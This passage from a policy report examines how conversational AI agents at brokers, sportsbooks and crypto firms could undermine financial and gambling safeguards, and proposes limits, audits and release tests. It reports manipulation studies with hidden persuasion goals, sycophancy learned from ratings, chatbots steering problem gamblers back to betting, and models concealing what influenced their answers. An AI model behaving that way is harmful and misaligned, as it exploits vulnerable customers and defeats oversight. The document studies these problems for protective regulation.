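The FCA published more specific expectations in November, on a page titled *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026). *FCA sets out expectations for agentic AI in financial services* (Albu, 2026) reports that firms and their senior managers remain responsible for compliance whether they build an AI system or buy it. They must understand how much autonomy the system has and what controls it needs. A British broker that hosted an agent would therefore struggle to avoid responsibility by stating, as Robinhood has, that it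 doesn't supervise or monitor the agents its customers use.

Albu also reports that the FCA wants AI providers to give clear disclaimers about the limits of their models' financial advice, backed by safeguards in how they operate. A week later, the regulator called for clear limits on agents, according to *FCA says consumer control is vital for agentic AI* (O'Hanlon, 2026).

None of these are new AI rules, and the FCA says it doesn't plan any. Firms had found it hard to work out how the existing rules apply to AI, according to LawFuel's *Law & AI* (2026), and a parliamentary committee asked the FCA for practical guidance by the end of 2026. The FCA published examples of good and poor practice on 19 October. A&O Shearman's *Report issued by the Mills Review* predicts that the Duty will stay unchanged, but that how it applies to autonomous AI will be clarified.

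The Duty doesn't cover gambling. It also binds only firms that the FCA has authorised, and many crypto exchanges are just registered with it under money-laundering law. The government's full crypto regime, due to begin in October 2027, would bring these exchanges under the FCA's wider powers.

### How a conversation could defeat each rule

Most of the specific rules apply to a firm's agent as much as to its app, because they restrict what the firm does and not which tool it uses. The harder problem is what the agent says around them:

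| Rule | Does the wording cover a firm's agent? | How a conversation could defeat the purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Financial vulnerability check | Yes | The customer passes the check, and the agent ignores a message about losing their job |
| Slot stake and speed limits | Yes | The agent encourages another hour at £5 a spin |
| Consent to marketing | Yes for messages it sends first; unclear for replies | A question about football leads to a pitch for roulette |
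| Limits on bonuses | Yes | The agent mentions a permitted bonus just after a painful loss |
| Prompt to set a limit | Yes | "Pick a high number so it never gets in your way" |
| Self-exclusion | Yes, at licensed companies | The agent helps a customer plan their return on the day the exclusion ends |
| Crypto risk warning | Yes | "We have to show you this, but don't let it put you off" |
| Ban on crypto incentives | Yes for money and gifts; probably not for praise | "You've spotted this before everyone else" |
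| Client categorization | Yes | The agent suggests which box will get the customer through fastest |
| Appropriateness test | Yes | The agent coaches the customer until they pass |
| 24-hour wait | Yes | The agent sends cheerful price updates until the time is up |

Some of these replies would break other rules. Playing down a risk warning could make a crypto promotion misleading, and an authorised firm that coached customers through a test would probably breach the Consumer Duty. Other rules are less likely to cover the gambling examples unless the customer has shown signs of harm, in which case the Commission's rule on customer interaction would apply.

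The same conversations could also make the rules work better. An agent could explain volatility to someone who failed the appropriateness test, or use the 24-hour wait to ask what the money was for. A regulator that checked only whether the customer waited 24 hours couldn't tell this agent from one that spent the wait encouraging the customer to buy.

### Prompts, defaults and hard limits

Some of these measures depend on the customer's cooperation, and research on real gamblers suggests that such measures have small effects. Auer and Griffiths (2015) studied a message that appeared after 1,000 consecutive games on an online slot machine. They compared 800,000 randomly sampled sessions with a simple message to another 800,000 with a fuller one, which told players how unusual such long sessions were and addressed common mistaken beliefs. The fuller message doubled the share of players who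 stopped, but only from 0.67% to 1.39%.

Deposit limits depend more on the customer's choices. Ivanova, Magnusson and Carlbring (2019) randomly assigned 4,328 online gamblers to receive either no prompt to set a limit or a prompt at one of three moments around registration and their first deposit. Over the following 90 days, the prompted groups lost no less than the unprompted group. Customers chose their own limits, and a limit of £1,000 does nothing for someone who would have deposited £300. This is the closest evidence on Britain's requirement to prompt customers, and it suggests that a prompt alone won't reduce losses much.

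Some deposit limits may still work despite this result. Few people use voluntary limits, as at FanDuel, but a default limit would apply to everyone who didn't opt out, and would work better if customers had to wait before raising it. An agent could weaken a default limit by offering to remove it whenever a customer complained, but it couldn't offer to remove a hard limit such as the £5 cap on stakes.

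A hard limit will stop stakes above it, but that doesn't show how much harm it prevents. Customers who can't bet £20 a spin might play for longer or move to sports betting. National revenue figures can't isolate the limit's effect, because advertising, new games and the number of players also affect revenue.

The lower limit for young adults offers a better test. From 21 May 2025, a 24-year-old could stake up to £2 on a slot game, while a 25-year-old could stake up to £5. People just under and just over 25 are otherwise very similar, so researchers could compare their total losses, time spent playing and spending on other products. They would need records from several companies to see whether people moved their gambling to another company.

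Evaluation of the vulnerability checks is at an earlier stage. The Gambling Commission asked companies how they had carried out the checks at the £500 threshold, and planned more research on the effects of checks at £150. It is useful to know whether companies completed the checks, but more important to know whether customers with serious debts then gambled less.

A similar comparison for the crypto wait would measure how many first-time buyers don't return after 24 hours, and how much the others invest over the next few months. The wait doesn't protect someone who buys the same amount a day later. Random assignment, as in the FCA's trading-app experiment, would separate the effect of the wait from that of a rising or falling market.

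### The pull of unlicensed sites

Gambling companies argue that strict limits drive customers to sites that ignore the limits. The *Government response to consultation* reports that respondents to the consultation on slot stakes raised this risk. The argument is plausible, especially for customers used to staking £20 a spin. An unlicensed site can offer autoplay and large bonuses and operate outside Gamstop, so a customer who moves there loses every protection.

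The industry's figures are weaker than the argument. PwC (2021) estimated for the companies' trade group, the Betting and Gaming Council, that the number of people using unlicensed sites had risen from 210,000 to 460,000 in about two years. The estimate came from a survey, and people don't always know whether a site has a licence. The head of the Gambling Commission told MPs around the same time that the threat might be exaggerated.

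The increase PwC reported came before the autoplay ban, the vulnerability checks and the stake limits, so those rules can't have caused it. Earlier restrictions, such as the April 2020 ban on gambling with credit cards, might have contributed, but so might the pandemic, which closed betting shops and kept people at home. Frontier Economics (2024), in a later report for the same trade group, estimated that there were up to 1.5 million users. It used a different survey, so the difference between the two reports' figures doesn't measure growth.

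To test the objection, researchers would need to follow the same people before and after a limit took effect, ideally through their bank records, and compare the extra losses of those who moved to unlicensed sites with the savings of those who stayed. If a limit saved 1,000 customers £50 a month each, but 20 others moved and lost an extra £500 a month each, the total savings would be £50,000 a month and the extra losses £10,000, though those 20 could be the customers most at risk.

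General chatbots make it easier for customers to move to unlicensed casinos, since several have named such casinos when asked. Loosening the limits on licensed companies would do little to stop a self-excluded customer from using one after asking ChatGPT where else to play, because licensed companies cannot legally accept that customer's bets.

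## Which safeguards should apply to AI agents

Britain's £5 stake limit holds whatever a casino's agent says, but an agent can undo a risk warning with one cheerful sentence. Safeguards for agents therefore have to be judged partly by how well they survive a conversation. The nine cases examined so far also differ in who earns money from activity, what the software can do and how well anyone has measured its effect on risk:

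| Case | Who profits from more activity | What the agent or feature can do | What researchers, firms or regulators measured | Which duty applied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robinhood's earlier app | Robinhood, through rebates on orders | Show lists, notifications and confetti | Trades by very active beginners; which shares customers bought | Massachusetts rules on commercial honor and supervision |
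| Regulators' mock trading apps | Nobody | Send prompts, award points, rank traders | Number of trades, choice of shares, riskiness of holdings | None |
| Human-like advisers | Nobody | Recommend a portfolio, urge people on | Trust, perceived risk, advice followed, amounts invested | None |
| Language-model advisers | Nobody | Discuss shares, agree or disagree | Errors, trust, ranking of shares | None |
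| Robinhood Agents | Robinhood | Trade day and night | Number of accounts and money in them | Brokers' general duties; Regulation Best Interest disputed |
| Chatbots under US securities rules | The broker | Answer, suggest, place orders | Nothing | Regulation Best Interest for recommendations; FINRA's rules for all messages |
| AceAI | FanDuel, which keeps losing stakes | Build parlays | Number of queries | State betting rules |
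| DraftKings' prediction models | DraftKings | Choose who gets a bonus | Predicted response to bonuses, according to a former employee | State betting rules; New York's AI rule is only proposed |
| British gambling and crypto sales | Casinos, sportsbooks and crypto firms | Take bets, sell crypto | Effects of messages and prompts, but hardly any of hard limits | Gambling Commission and FCA rules |

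The best measurements come from experiments in which researchers randomly assigned people to different designs and recorded their choices. Nobody stood to profit from those choices, and the stakes were play money or small prizes. For products that earn money from customer activity, the public figures are mostly counts of accounts and queries, which don't measure extra risk. The duties that apply to a product depend more on its legal category than on its risk.

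Regulators will therefore have to choose safeguards before they have direct evidence on deployed agents. It makes sense to favour measures that place little burden on customers and would still be useful if an agent's warmth matters less than people fear.

### Targets and prompts

A firm's income may shape how its agent behaves. A regulator could try to prevent this by barring firms from training an agent, or paying the staff who run it, according to trading volume or customer losses. Nobody has compared agents trained with and without such targets, so the evidence is indirect. OpenAI's experience shows that training on user ratings can produce flattery nobody asked for, and DraftKings allegedly used a model that scored customers by their extra losses. The ban would do customers almost no harm, because firms could still reward accurate answers, solved problems and customers' understanding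 of what they have bought.

A ban on training agents to increase orders would be easy to evade. A firm could instead reward the agent for daily visits, which tend to lead to trades. It could also leave the training unchanged, test five personas for a month and keep the one that brought in the most orders, which amounts to training for orders. The ban would have to cover how a firm chooses between versions, and inspectors would need to see the figures product managers used to choose.

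The evidence is stronger for banning unprompted suggestions to trade or bet, which act directly on the customer's decision. Notifications raised trading by 11% in the British experiment, and studies of real brokerage customers are consistent with that result. Gathergood and colleagues note that, in the broker's records Arnold, Pelster and Subrahmanyam analysed, leverage rose most after a notification among younger, male and less experienced investors. They also describe an experiment by Chapkovski, Khapko and Zoican in which some participants traded on notifications of recent price moves, even though those moves carried no information about future ones.

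A total ban on messages would be too broad, because customers need to hear about a margin call or a suspicious login, and many want an alert when a share reaches a price they have chosen. Exempting these messages would keep most of the ban's benefit. Firms would probably respond by moving prompts into the conversation, for example by ending an answer about last night's score with "Want me to add Tatum to a parlay?" The rule should treat such a follow-up as a prompt unless the customer had asked for a suggestion. It should also stop the agent from treating a yes to "Shall I keep you posted?" as permission for a month of sales messages.

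### Tone, praise and one-sided facts

A rule requiring a plain tone would target the effect of an agent's persona on trust, but the evidence for that effect is mixed. In Reani and colleagues' experiment, a friendlier style had no significant effect on trust. Cheng and colleagues found that supportive answers changed people's judgements but a warm style didn't. The rule should therefore focus on endorsement. When discussing a risky action, an agent shouldn't praise the customer, the plan or an earlier win, and it should state the most important fact against the plan. It could still express sympathy to someone who has lost $1,500.

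This would cost little, but a firm could comply by removing the compliments and keeping a one-sided selection of facts, which a filter for suspicious phrases wouldn't catch. In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) gave Google's Gemini 3 Pro a hidden goal of changing people's minds about a public policy. They also told one version to use tactics such as appeals to guilt, fear or social pressure. That version used such tactics in 30.3% of its replies, and the other in 8.8%. Appeals to fear and guilt were associated with less persuasion. A regulator that counted manipulative phrases would have judged one version far worse, although the two were about equally successful at changing people's minds.

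### Checks before a suggestion

A suitability check would require the firm to know the customer's finances, goals, time horizon and experience before suggesting anything, and to rule out products that don't fit. No bet is suitable as an investment, so a sportsbook would instead check whether the customer can afford to lose the money.

Hildebrand and Bergner's experiment is the best reason for such a check, because most people who used the friendly chat accepted a portfolio that contradicted their own risk profile. Copying other investors can also lead people to take more risk. Gathergood and colleagues cite a laboratory experiment by Broihanne, commissioned by the French financial regulator, in which participants divided money between a safe and a risky asset. Those who could copy the recent top performer put more into the risky one. An agent that says "this is what our best traders hold"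 could have a similar effect.

The check takes time, and some people will give up before they finish it. Firms could get around it by calling a suggestion "information" or by letting the agent coach customers through the questions. Coaching would repeat the failure of Robinhood's approval bots in a new form. The agent that talks to customers therefore shouldn't be able to run the check or edit the answers. If a customer later contradicts an answer in the chat, the system should reopen the check before the agent suggests anything else.

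### Limits outside the model

Waiting periods and hard limits directly restrict what the customer can do, so they don't depend on any theory of trust. There is still little direct evidence of how much harm they prevent, but there is good reason to think they suit agents. In Lee and colleagues' slot-machine tests, a model that could change its stake after each loss went bankrupt far more often than one that couldn't. A cap on each trade would still let an agent change its stake in this way.

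A limit written into an agent's instructions is weak because a customer may be able to persuade the agent to ignore it. The firm should enforce limits in the system that accepts orders, and the agent should have no tool for changing them. Customers could lower a limit immediately but would have to wait a day to raise it. An agent that trades unattended also needs a cap on its total trading and should stop once its losses reach a set amount. For the busy overnight Loop in the earlier Robinhood example, a cap of 50 trades a month would cut the cost from $84 to $10.

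A waiting period may make a customer who has researched a purchase for weeks miss a good price, and delaying a sale could trap someone in a falling investment. Waits should therefore apply to first purchases of high-risk products and to higher limits, but never to selling, withdrawing or stopping. A firm could still use the wait to encourage the customer to go ahead, so the agent shouldn't raise the subject again until the customer does.

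### After losses, disclosures and self-exclusion

An agent should behave differently once a customer has lost heavily or disclosed harm, because that is when loss chasing starts. The evidence that agents get this wrong is mostly anecdotal. For example, a reporter asked chatbots a question that mentioned a gambling problem, and they then went back to giving betting tips. No published trial shows that a changed response reduces losses. But the mildest response, a day without suggested trades or bets, would do very little harm to a customer flagged by mistake. If a customer clearly says something like "I borrowed money for this", suggestions and bonuses should stop until a trained employee has stepped in.

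That stop should also cover marketing emails and any other agents the firm runs. Firms could evade the rule by defining harm narrowly. If only the word "addicted" triggers the stop, a customer who writes "my wife can't find out about this" won't trigger it. Regulators could test for this by sending the agent several hundred differently worded disclosures of harm.

Self-exclusion can block a customer from betting before they talk to an agent. It already binds a licensed British company's own agent, but the larger gap is software the customer controls. Someone who excludes themselves could later ask a personal agent to find a way back in. The company that takes the bet should check whether the person whose money is at stake is on the exclusion list, whichever agent sends the order. That requires identity checks and some loss of privacy. The lists should also cover event contracts on sport.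 Otherwise, an excluded bettor could ask a trading agent to buy a contract on a match when a sportsbook would have to refuse their bet. These measures would not stop an unlicensed site from accepting the bet.

### What an audit has to see

Stored conversations let someone find out which link has failed, though they don't break any link themselves. The record should include the agent's instructions, the model version, any customer information it retrieved and the resulting orders, because the visible chat may not show the most important influence. Zhao and colleagues gave models misleading profiles of users through a memory tool. On tasks that required finding documents and calculating an answer, 95% of GPT-5.2's wrong answers and all of Claude Opus 4.5's didn't mention the profile's influence, so an auditor who read only the replies would have seen what looked like ordinary mistakes.

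Auditors also can't rely on another language model to read the transcripts for them. When Akbulut and colleagues used one to spot manipulative tactics, it agreed with experts on 94.8% of clear examples, but with ordinary raters on only 57.3% of a harder set. An audit should therefore compare the trades or bets of customers who used different versions of the agent, and use the transcripts to explain any difference.

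Conversations about debt and addiction are sensitive, and a firm that keeps them to protect customers could also use them for marketing. The rule should ban their use for marketing, limit how long firms keep the records, and let outside auditors see them without customers' names. Firms may also try to store only the final text of the agent's replies. An auditor can check for this by asking the firm to regenerate a sample of replies from its records.

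### A test before release

An audit finds harm after customers have suffered it, but a firm could learn much of the same information before release by comparing the agent it wants to launch with a version that uses plain language.

The closest existing model is the financial part of an experiment by Akbulut and colleagues. About 3,300 people in the UK, the US and India divided a hypothetical sum between a steady fund and a risky one. Some then chatted with Gemini 3 Pro, which secretly promoted one of the funds, while others read cards that favoured one. Participants could then keep a small bonus or invest it in their chosen mix, knowing they had been told it might double or halve. Among those who chatted, 62% invested some of the bonus when Gemini had instructions to manipulate them and 60% when it had only the hidden goal of promoting a fund, compared with 52% of those who read cards.

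This experiment is good evidence that a chat can get people to commit money. It doesn't show how a warm persona affects how much risk people take, because the control group had no agent and the published totals combine people the model steered toward the steady fund with people it steered toward the risky one. Responses in India also differed from those in the other two countries, so a firm should run its test wherever it plans to launch.

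A release test would need a different comparison. Participants would use a mock version of the app over several sessions, and the firm would randomly assign them to a neutral or a warm agent with the same model, products, prices and facts. A language model told to be cheerful may leave out drawbacks, so both agents would have to state the same costs and chances of loss before an order, and researchers would check that they had. The test would measure all four parts of risk-taking:

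| Part of risk-taking | Measure |
|---|---|
| How often people act | Trades or bets per session |
| How much they commit | Average share of the balance in each trade or bet |
| How risky the product is | Share of people who choose a high-risk product (main outcome) |
| Whether they continue after losses | Number and size of trades or bets after a loss, in that session and over the next two weeks |

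If the warm agent leads people to take more risk, different people will lose money in the two groups, so comparing only the losers on the last measure would be misleading. The researchers could avoid this by giving everyone the same holding at the start of the second session and having it fall by 15%. They could then compare the whole sample after the same loss.

The number of participants depends on the smallest increase worth detecting. Suppose 20% of people choose a high-risk product with the neutral agent, and the firm wants to detect a rise to 22%. The standard formula is:

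**people per group = 7.84 × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] ÷ (*p*₂ − *p*₁)²**

Here *p*₁ is 0.20 and *p*₂ is 0.22. The 7.84 is (1.96 + 0.84)², where 1.96 corresponds to a 5% risk of a false alarm and 0.84 to an 80% chance of detecting a real rise. The result is 7.84 × (0.16 + 0.1716) ÷ 0.0004, or about 6,500 people per group and 13,000 in total. With 1,100 per group, roughly the size of the groups in the Gemini experiment, the test could reliably detect only a rise to 25% or more. Among a million customers, a rise from 20% to 22% means 20,000 more people.

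To pass, a firm should have to show that the top of the 95% confidence interval for the increase is below two percentage points. If it only had to find no significant effect, it could pass by running a small test. Under the stricter rule, a small test would nearly always fail because its interval would be too wide. With 6,500 people per group, the interval would extend about 1.4 points either side of the estimate, and an agent with no effect would pass about four times in five. If any of the four measures could block a release, each would need a stricter threshold, and keeping the same chance of detecting a two-point rise in the main one would take about 9,200 people per group.

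At an assumed $10 per participant, a test with 13,000 people would cost $130,000. That is a small expense for Robinhood but not for a start-up, so a regulator could run a shared test platform for small firms. Firms would also have to repeat the test after a major change of model or persona, since an update can change an agent's behaviour within days.

### Running the test ethically

The test deliberately exposes people to an agent that may encourage risk, so participants should not be able to lose their own money. They would receive a guaranteed payment and a small bonus that depends on their choices. They would know they were talking to an AI and that researchers were comparing versions of it, but not which version they had.

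The study by Akbulut and colleagues is a useful precedent for testing these agents. An internal ethics committee chaired by independent academics supervised it, and at the end participants received an explanation of the experiment and had to take a quiz to check that they had understood it. A trading or betting firm has more to gain from a favourable result, so its committee should be independent of the firm, and the firm should register what it will measure before the test begins.

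The hardest question is whether to test the agent on people with gambling problems. Including them could harm them, even with play money, but leaving them out would make the agent look safer than it is. A reasonable compromise is to screen them out of the main test, then have treatment professionals and people in recovery examine how the agent responds to simulated customers with gambling problems.

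Tests with play money can't show how customers behave with their savings, so a second stage would give the agent to a random group of consenting customers. Every other safeguard would apply, and an independent monitor could stop the trial if losses or signs of harm rose in one group. Releasing an untested persona to everyone is also an experiment on customers, but without a control group or anyone empowered to stop it. People who object to any experiment on customers would therefore have reason to object to an untested release too.

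### What the EU AI Act would require a regulator to prove

The EU's AI Act already bans some manipulation by AI, and the ban applies to trading and betting agents as it does to any other AI system. Article 5(1)(a) sets four conditions, and a regulator has to prove them all. The European Commission's *Guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act*, from February 2025, explain how it reads them:

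| What the regulator must prove | How it could apply to a broker's agent | Where the case could fail |
|---|---|---|
| A company marketed, supplied or used an AI system | The broker offers the agent to customers | Little to dispute |
| The system used subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques | It tailors praise to a customer's losses to get another order | Friendliness and accurate arguments may be lawful persuasion |
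| The technique aimed to distort behaviour materially, or had that effect, by appreciably impairing people's ability to make an informed decision | Customers buy options that they would otherwise have refused | A small average effect may not show a serious impairment |
| The distorted behaviour caused significant harm or was reasonably likely to | Customers lose savings that they need | Small, isolated losses won't be enough |

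The regulator also has to show a plausible causal link from the technique to the decision and from the decision to the harm. It doesn't have to prove that the firm intended either one. Despite the word "purposefully" in the ban, the European Commission says it can cover a system that picked up manipulative techniques in training, including from human feedback. That could include an agent that learned to flatter customers because they rated flattery highly. The ban shouldn't apply if the manipulation is incidental and the firm has taken suitable steps to prevent likely harm.

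A release test would provide much of the missing proof. If customers who used the warm agent chose riskier products than those who used the neutral one, the regulator would have evidence that the agent affected behaviour, and the firm could hardly say it hadn't foreseen the harm. Firms therefore have a reason to avoid the test unless the law requires it. The Act doesn't cover testing in a mock app before release, but it does cover the second stage, a trial with real customers, so that trial couldn't include a banned agent.

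Article 5(1)(b) bans AI systems that exploit vulnerability due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation. The regulator still has to prove material distortion and significant harm, but not that the system impaired the person's ability to make an informed decision. The guidelines say that over-indebtedness can count as a vulnerability, while loneliness and grievances that anyone might experience don't. An agent that used a customer's debts to sell leveraged trading as a way out could therefore fall under the ban. A solvent customer who is upset after a bad night wouldn't qualify on that ground. Someone with a gambling addiction might have to show that it amounted to a disability, though the first ban could still protect both customers.

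Breaking either ban can cost a company €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Enforcement began only on 2 August 2026. The European Commission's AI Office handles systems from the company that made the underlying model, such as ChatGPT, and national authorities handle most others (*Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*, 2026). A national authority would usually handle a broker's agent built on OpenAI's model. The European Parliament's Members' Research Service (2026) reports concern that this division could make enforcement uneven.

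The European Commission concluded in May 2026 that the AI Act's bans already cover the most harmful AI-enabled dark patterns and addictive designs (*Report adopted pursuant to Article 112(1) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1689*). But member states told the Commission that they had little practical experience on which to judge the bans. The guidelines on the bans aren't binding, and Germany's regulator says on its page *Prohibited practices* that each case needs its own assessment.

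Consumer law may offer an easier route because it does not require significant harm. A regulator needs to show only that an unfair practice is likely to affect an average consumer's decision. On 11 November 2026, the Commission proposed to replace the main directive in this area with a regulation that adds nearly twenty obligations, according to the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026). The regulation would address AI agents that act on people's behalf. Parliament and the member states have yet to take positions.

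*European Commission to better protect consumers from online scams* (The Brussels Times, 2026) reports that the European Commission's proposal would let users switch off addictive features, including pop-ups that encourage additional purchases. Domínguez de Olazábal (2026) objects in *The EU Promises Digital Fairness* that the plan leaves too much of the work to users. The low use of deposit limits at FanDuel supports that objection. An agent's sales prompts should be off unless the customer turns them on.

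### Freedom, cheap advice and general chatbots

Some customers will find these safeguards paternalistic, and they have a point about hard limits. An adult who can afford to lose £20 on a spin can't do so at a British online casino. Most of the other safeguards restrict the firm rather than the customer. If an agent can't praise a trade or send sales prompts, the customer can still make all the same trades, and may understand them better. The case for overriding a customer's choice is strongest for products where customers lose money on average, and when the customer has just lost a lot. It is much weaker for someone buying shares with spare savings, so waits and limits should be lighter there.

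Losing cheap advice would be a more serious problem, because an agent that moved over-cautious savers from cash into a diversified fund would probably help them. If every suggestion brought legal risk, firms might switch off the helpful ones first. Regulators can reduce this risk by exempting general education and explanations of costs from the suitability check, and by keeping the check short for cheap, diversified funds. The release test should likewise count high-risk products, not every move out of cash. The test costs $130,000, or 13 cents each across a million customers.

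Customers can also ask a general chatbot, which has no record of their limits, losses or exclusions. Strict rules for brokers and sportsbooks could push some customers to these chatbots, though nobody has measured how many. But a chatbot can't fill an order by itself. Even when a customer trades inside ChatGPT, as Liquid's Co-Invest allows, a company has to accept the order and hold the money. That company should have to apply limits, waiting periods and self-exclusion wherever the conversation took place. Rules on praise and prompts are harder to extend to general chatbots, although the AI Act's bans already apply to them in the EU. These chatbots could therefore still encourage a customer to place a risky trade or bet.
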